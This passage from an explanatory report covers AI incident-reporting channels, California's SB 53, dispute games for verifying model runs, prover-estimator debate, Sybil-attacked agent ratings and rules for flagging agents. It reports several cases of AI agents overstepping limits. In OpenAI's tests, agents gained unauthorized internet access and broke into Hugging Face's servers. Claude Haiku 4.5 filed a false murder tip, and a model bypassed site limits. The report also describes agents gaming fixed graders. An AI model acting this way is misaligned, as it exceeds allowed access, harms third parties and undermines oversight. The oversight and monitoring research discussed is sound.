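The program also needs a reliable way to recognize a failure. It is easy to tell whether a model has revealed a secret number, but hard to tell whether it has given harmful advice. The automated scoring tools available in 2024 confused participants more than they helped, and McGregor and colleagues thought letting reporters label the outputs themselves would have been the best single improvement. A company could have a person check a random sample of those labels. Today's models would probably score outputs better than those of 2024, but a reporter might then search for answers that fool the scorer.

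Rerunning reported prompts also doesn't filter out near-duplicates, because a thousand rewordings of one real weakness would all pass. A company could wait to decide on rewards until it has tried to fix the weakness, then run all the prompts again. If the fix stops several prompts from working, they probably had the same cause and could share one reward.

### California's public channel

Some reporting channels exist because the law requires them. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national regulators. California went further in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which lets members of the public, as well as developers of the most advanced models, report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency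 Services (Cal OES). Both groups report confidentially through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

The law filters reports partly by who sends them. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It could therefore ignore all public reports if it received too many. The reporting form would not help it choose which ones to read, because it requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, none of which a program can verify.

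The other filter is the definition of an incident, which covers only a short list of events such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour outside a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had gained unauthorized internet access and broken into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. In August, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The official's office added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

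A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but one that excludes an event like this is hard to defend. A high threshold also discards useful warnings. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. They think compulsory reporting may suit severe AI incidents, and note that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary but could also be compulsory. Since the attack, OpenAI itself has called for a stronger SB 53.

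Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well the channel works. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions that go to legislators and the governor may have parts blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so a report from the public that it never opens will not be counted. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make.

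### When "spam" becomes an excuse

Companies have good reasons to filter reports. In 2024, spot checks found that several people's own data did not support their claims, and McGregor and colleagues say a commercial programme would have blocked them. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can swamp a channel meant for safety reports. A report of a dangerous flaw might then sit for weeks behind complaints about rude or unhelpful answers.

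But a company that judges reports about its own product also has reasons to reject valid ones, since confirmed flaws cost money to repair and may embarrass it. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear American rules on reporting safety defects by denying that defects existed, giving regulators confusing answers and insisting that problems were unrelated to safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the same defects the regulator had identified. An AI company could similarly dismiss a critic's reports as duplicates, policy disagreements or spam, and the critic would have no way to prove otherwise.

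Publishing the number of rejected reports and the reasons for rejection would make this harder, as would an independent reviewer. At the 2024 event, volunteers took the reporters' side in discussions with the panel and helped them improve rejected reports. Wei and Heim also suggest that experts may need a different channel from ordinary users, which would keep technical findings out of the general queue. First-time reporters without credentials would still need a way into the expert channel, such as submitting a test that a program can rerun.

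Aviation shows that a reporting channel can handle many reports if people trust whoever runs it. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA runs the system but does not regulate airlines, so people can admit mistakes without much fear of punishment. An attempt to copy the system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details about their models.

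## Can anyone be allowed to challenge what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a model that acts on its own, for example by sending messages, editing files or buying things. A company can rerun a prompt to see how often a model fails, but an agent may have taken the disputed action only once. A challenge can determine who gets the money for the job, the agent's rating, or whether it may keep working.

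### Wrong model, missing pages, bad answer

Suppose a client hires a stranger's agent to translate a contract for $200. The client, or anyone else who sees the result, might make one of these complaints:

- The operator promised an expensive model but ran a cheap one. Someone can rerun the promised model and compare the results.
- The translation leaves out three of the contract's 40 clauses. A program can count them.
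- The translation makes a penalty sound optional. Someone who knows both languages has to judge.

It is safe to let strangers complain about missing clauses, because checking a false complaint only takes another run of the counting program. But a translation can have all 40 clauses and still be useless.

The rule for releasing payment also affects how easily challenges can be abused. In *ERC-8004*, a thread on an Ethereum developers' forum, one participant suggests holding the client's money until voters approve the work, a trusted third party reruns the job, the operator proves with secure hardware that the job ran, or a deadline passes without a dispute. If disputing before the deadline is free, the client can freeze the payment and offer to drop the dispute for a discount, as in a nuisance suit.

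### Did the operator run the right model?

Refereed delegation can settle this complaint. Several providers run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. *opML* (2024) applied the idea to AI models on blockchains, using the same bisection game as rollups to narrow each dispute to a single instruction.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted it to larger models for the company Gensyn. If two providers disagree about the result of training a model, each sends the referee short fingerprints of the model taken at regular points during training. The referee finds the first stretch of training where the fingerprints diverge. Both providers rerun that stretch with more frequent fingerprints, repeating this until they reach a single training step. The referee then finds the first mathematical operation in that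 step they disagree on, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method works only if honest providers get the same result, down to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. Different chips split up long sums in different ways, so two honest providers could get into a dispute that one of them must lose.

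Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the additions on every chip. This makes the chips slower:

| Model and chip | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

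Two providers that each take 58% longer use about 3.2 times as much computing as one ordinary run. In the table's worst case, they use 9.5 times as much. A cryptographic proof of the same computation would take at least 10,000 times as much. But the tests covered only small models on single chips, at a higher numerical precision than most companies use, and large models usually run on many chips.

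Opening such a system to anyone would also invite frivolous challenges. A challenger can invent fingerprints for free, while the honest provider has to rerun real training. With 20 fingerprints at each level, the provider reruns

1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … = 1/19, or about 5.3%

of the training. If the original run cost $100,000, a false challenge costs the provider about $5,300, so the challenger's bond should be at least that large. Arun and colleagues leave payments for future work and suggest BoLD, Arbitrum's dispute system, as a possible model.

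The system also needs at least one honest provider. If all the providers return the same wrong result, nobody disputes it, and if they return different wrong results, the referee still accepts one of them.

*Fortytwo* (2025) puts the usual challenge period for *opML*-style systems at seven days, which it considers too long for most practical uses. It also reports that one such service, run by ORA Protocol, had processed millions of requests without a successful attack, and credits the rule that frivolous challengers lose their stakes, though the record would be the same if nobody had tried to attack it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) points out that a dispute can also expose the client's prompts, because the parties have to reproduce the full computation.

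None of this shows that an answer is good. The operator wins the dispute if the promised model ran correctly, even if it produced a misleading translation. Rerunning the model also cannot show whether an agent was right to trust a web page that has since changed.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A second AI model could grade the translation cheaply. But agents that train against a fixed grader may learn to produce nonsense that it scores highly, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*. Human experts are harder to fool this way but cost far more.

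AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to reduce the human judgement needed to check an answer. Two models argue about the answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. Suppose a coding agent submits a large change to a program, and a second model reports that one function returns the wrong value. The agent traces the function step by step, and the second model disputes a step that relies on a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses, which a human can check without reading the rest of the code.

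This works only if the critic can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it can't. An agent claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both the agent and the critic that the number has a factor, but no known method can find the factor in a reasonable time. The agent divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. The critic has to choose an interval to dispute, and the agent then divides that interval into ten. If only one interval contains a factor each time, a critic that guesses has one chance in ten billion of choosing the right interval ten times in a row.

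This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which also arose unintentionally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. In a system with bonds, it would be especially unfair to honest challengers. Someone who knows that an agent's work contains a mistake but cannot say where would lose the bond, just like someone who made the accusation up.

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 proposal, avoids the problem by requiring a complete written argument that a human could check at any point. The coding agent would have to document every part of its change in enough detail to answer any criticism. An honest model can then win with a reasonable amount of computing, but the agent has to write this documentation even if nobody challenges the work.

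### Letting the critic be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to find the mistake. The agent, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, and a human judges the last claim.

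Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator assigns each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can do no better than pick one at random. It will probably pick a true one, and then the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so hiding a mistake earns it almost nothing.

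Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can expect a positive reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, even one with an unstable argument, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing. The bound on that computing grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can present only a few claims at a time.

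An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change that, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. An argument with 20 parts that fails if any one of them is wrong has a ρ of 20, and the same doubts could overturn it up to 20% of the time.

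Some correct work is fragile because a single error would break it, as one wrong character can break a program. An estimator can defeat a fragile argument by doubting many of its parts a little. The game then rejects good work as well as bad, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider safer than accepting bad work. For an agent's operator, this means a frivolous critic could win a challenge to correct work.

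The guarantee against dishonest provers is also an average over many questions. That suits the game's intended purpose, training models, but someone with a bond at stake in a single dispute needs that ruling to be right. The proof has also needed repair, because the original version of the main theorem contained an error. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed it in a later revision.

### Ratings for less than a cent

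Systems already in use mostly rely on ratings. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has been live since January 2026. It has one registry for agents' identities and another for feedback about them. A third, for independent checks of their work, was not yet running on the main networks when Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the system in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. The public evidence of abuse therefore concerns false ratings rather than formal disputes.

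Xiong and colleagues collected records from three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each chain had a valid registration file with at least one service address. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, even if they have never used it. An owner can get around this restriction by rating the agent from a new account.

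To look for Sybil attacks, they traced which reviewers had received their first coins from the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Scored feedback from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
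| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Besides sharing a funding source, the flagged groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Shared funding alone does not prove a Sybil attack, because two honest customers of the same exchange may get their first coins from one account. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task.

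A bad rating costs as little as a good one. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. On Base, the median agent for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received $0.70. If one $0.0027 rating cost such an agent $0.70 in business, the griefing factor would be about 259.

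The study does not show that anyone has ruined a rival this way. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged feedback lowered the scores of agents that also had other feedback, by a median of 9.1 points, but on Ethereum it raised them by 11. It is also unclear how many clients check these averages before choosing an agent.

Using the median instead of the average would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the result. Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's influence and tying each rating to a real payment or task. A rival would then have to buy something from an agent before giving it a bad rating. An owner could still buy from their own agent, get the money back and leave a glowing review, so this requirement works better against griefing than against self-promotion. It would also prevent ratings from people who were harmed by an agent but were never its customers, such as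 the recipients of its spam.

Another proposal, *AgentValve* (2026), limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to strangers. An attacker can create any number of fake agents, but together they get no more trust than honest agents have extended to their part of the network. This makes Sybil attacks much less useful, though a new agent that nobody vouches for starts with little trust.

Some developers are also building formal challenge systems. One describes a service called AgentChain in the *ERC-8004* thread. A worker locks up collateral and delivers a result, which anyone may dispute during a challenge window. Bisection then narrows the dispute from a computation of 4 billion steps to a single step in 11 rounds. The winner collects both sides' bonds, so a worker could recover the collateral by disputing their own false result from a second account, as on OP Mainnet.

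### Should a flag stop the agent?

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, earning its owner $1 for each, and 1% of them are faulty. People flag 80 of the 100 faulty actions and 320 good ones, so 20% of the flags are right. Each review takes 15 minutes and costs $15, and a reviewer is always available. Now suppose each flag requires a $15 bond, which pays for the review if the flag is wrong, and people flag only 60 faulty actions and 40 good ones.

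If every free flag stops the agent, it works for 3.6 minutes and completes 25 actions before a flag makes it wait 15 minutes for a review. It spends 81% of the day waiting. With bonds, it works for 14.4 minutes between flags and spends about half the day waiting.

| Rule | Actions completed | Review cost, less forfeited bonds | Faults corrected | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on every free flag | 1,935 | $1,161 | 15 | 4 |
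| Stop on every bonded flag | 4,898 | $441 | 29 | 20 |
| Keep working, review a random quarter of free flags | 10,000 | $1,500 | 20 | 80 |
| Keep working, review every bonded flag | 10,000 | $900 | 60 | 40 |

In this example, stopping leaves fewer faults only because the agent does less work. With bonded flags, 0.4% of completed actions are uncorrected faults whether or not the agent stops. An owner could also cut these faults from 40 a day to 20 by switching the agent off for half the day.

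Stopping the agent helps when it is likely to repeat a fault, for example because it has misunderstood its instructions, or when nobody can undo its next mistake. Usually, though, the owner can hold a single risky action, such as a large payment, and let the agent carry on with everything else.

When flags are free, reviewing them costs $75 per corrected fault, because only one flag in five is right. That is worthwhile only if an uncorrected fault does more than $75 of damage. Requiring bonds cuts the cost to $15 per corrected fault, but people then report 20 fewer faults a day.

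AI can do much of the sorting when there are too many flags for people. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases in which a model had broken into a real company's systems during testing. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Having people review every flagged record at $15 each would have cost $138 million. Finding four known incidents is only a small test of how many serious ones such a search would miss.

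### What would it cost a rival to stop the agent?

If each flag stops the agent for a 15-minute review, 96 well-timed flags keep it idle for a day, and its owner loses $10,000. Free flags cost a rival almost nothing. If each flag requires a $15 bond, the rival loses $1,440, or about $1 for every $7 the owner loses (a griefing factor of about 7). Slower reviews make the attack cheaper. If each review takes four hours, the rival needs only six flags and loses $90, which raises the griefing factor to 111.

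A rival may also gain customers. If a fifth of the lost business goes to the rival, the attack brings in $2,000 a day. To make the attack unprofitable, the bond would have to exceed about $21 with 15-minute reviews and $333 with four-hour reviews. A bond of more than $333 would put off most honest people.

A rival can also keep an agent idle with true reports. If the agent makes 100 mistakes on a normal day, a rival who finds 96 of them and reports one every 15 minutes could stop it from working for the whole next day without losing a bond. No bond can prevent this, but the owner can make it harmless by letting each report hold up only the action it concerns, or by stopping the whole agent only for faults that are serious or likely to repeat.

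If the agent keeps working, false flags can still crowd out the real ones. Suppose a rival adds 10,000 free flags a day and the reviewers still choose 100 at random. They will find fewer than one real fault a day on average, instead of 20. Reviewers can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the agent's actions, flagged or not. They will find only one fault a day on average in a sample of 100, but a rival cannot change that by sending more flags.

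### When an agent files the false report

Agents can also send reports to systems meant for people. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model had instructions to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in the form as if it might have information about a real murder.

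The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later, and then found it in the site's records. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police complained about the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and reports that the cases found had minimal real-world effect. Fortune reports another case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

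The Philadelphia tip did little harm because a filter caught it. A more convincing one might have taken up a detective's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The usual deterrents would not have helped, because nobody was trying to waste police time or make money, and the police can't reasonably ask witnesses to a murder for a deposit.

The company running the agent is in a better position to prevent such reports. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That does not cover agents that customers use on the open web, often to fill in forms. Companies could require a person's approval before an agent submits anything to the police, a court or a regulator. This would slow down some honest reports, but users could still send urgent ones themselves.

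Companies also need to check what their agents have already sent. If an agent sends one false report to each of 100 organizations, each organization sees a single odd message and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The company that runs the agent can find all 100 reports by checking its own records.
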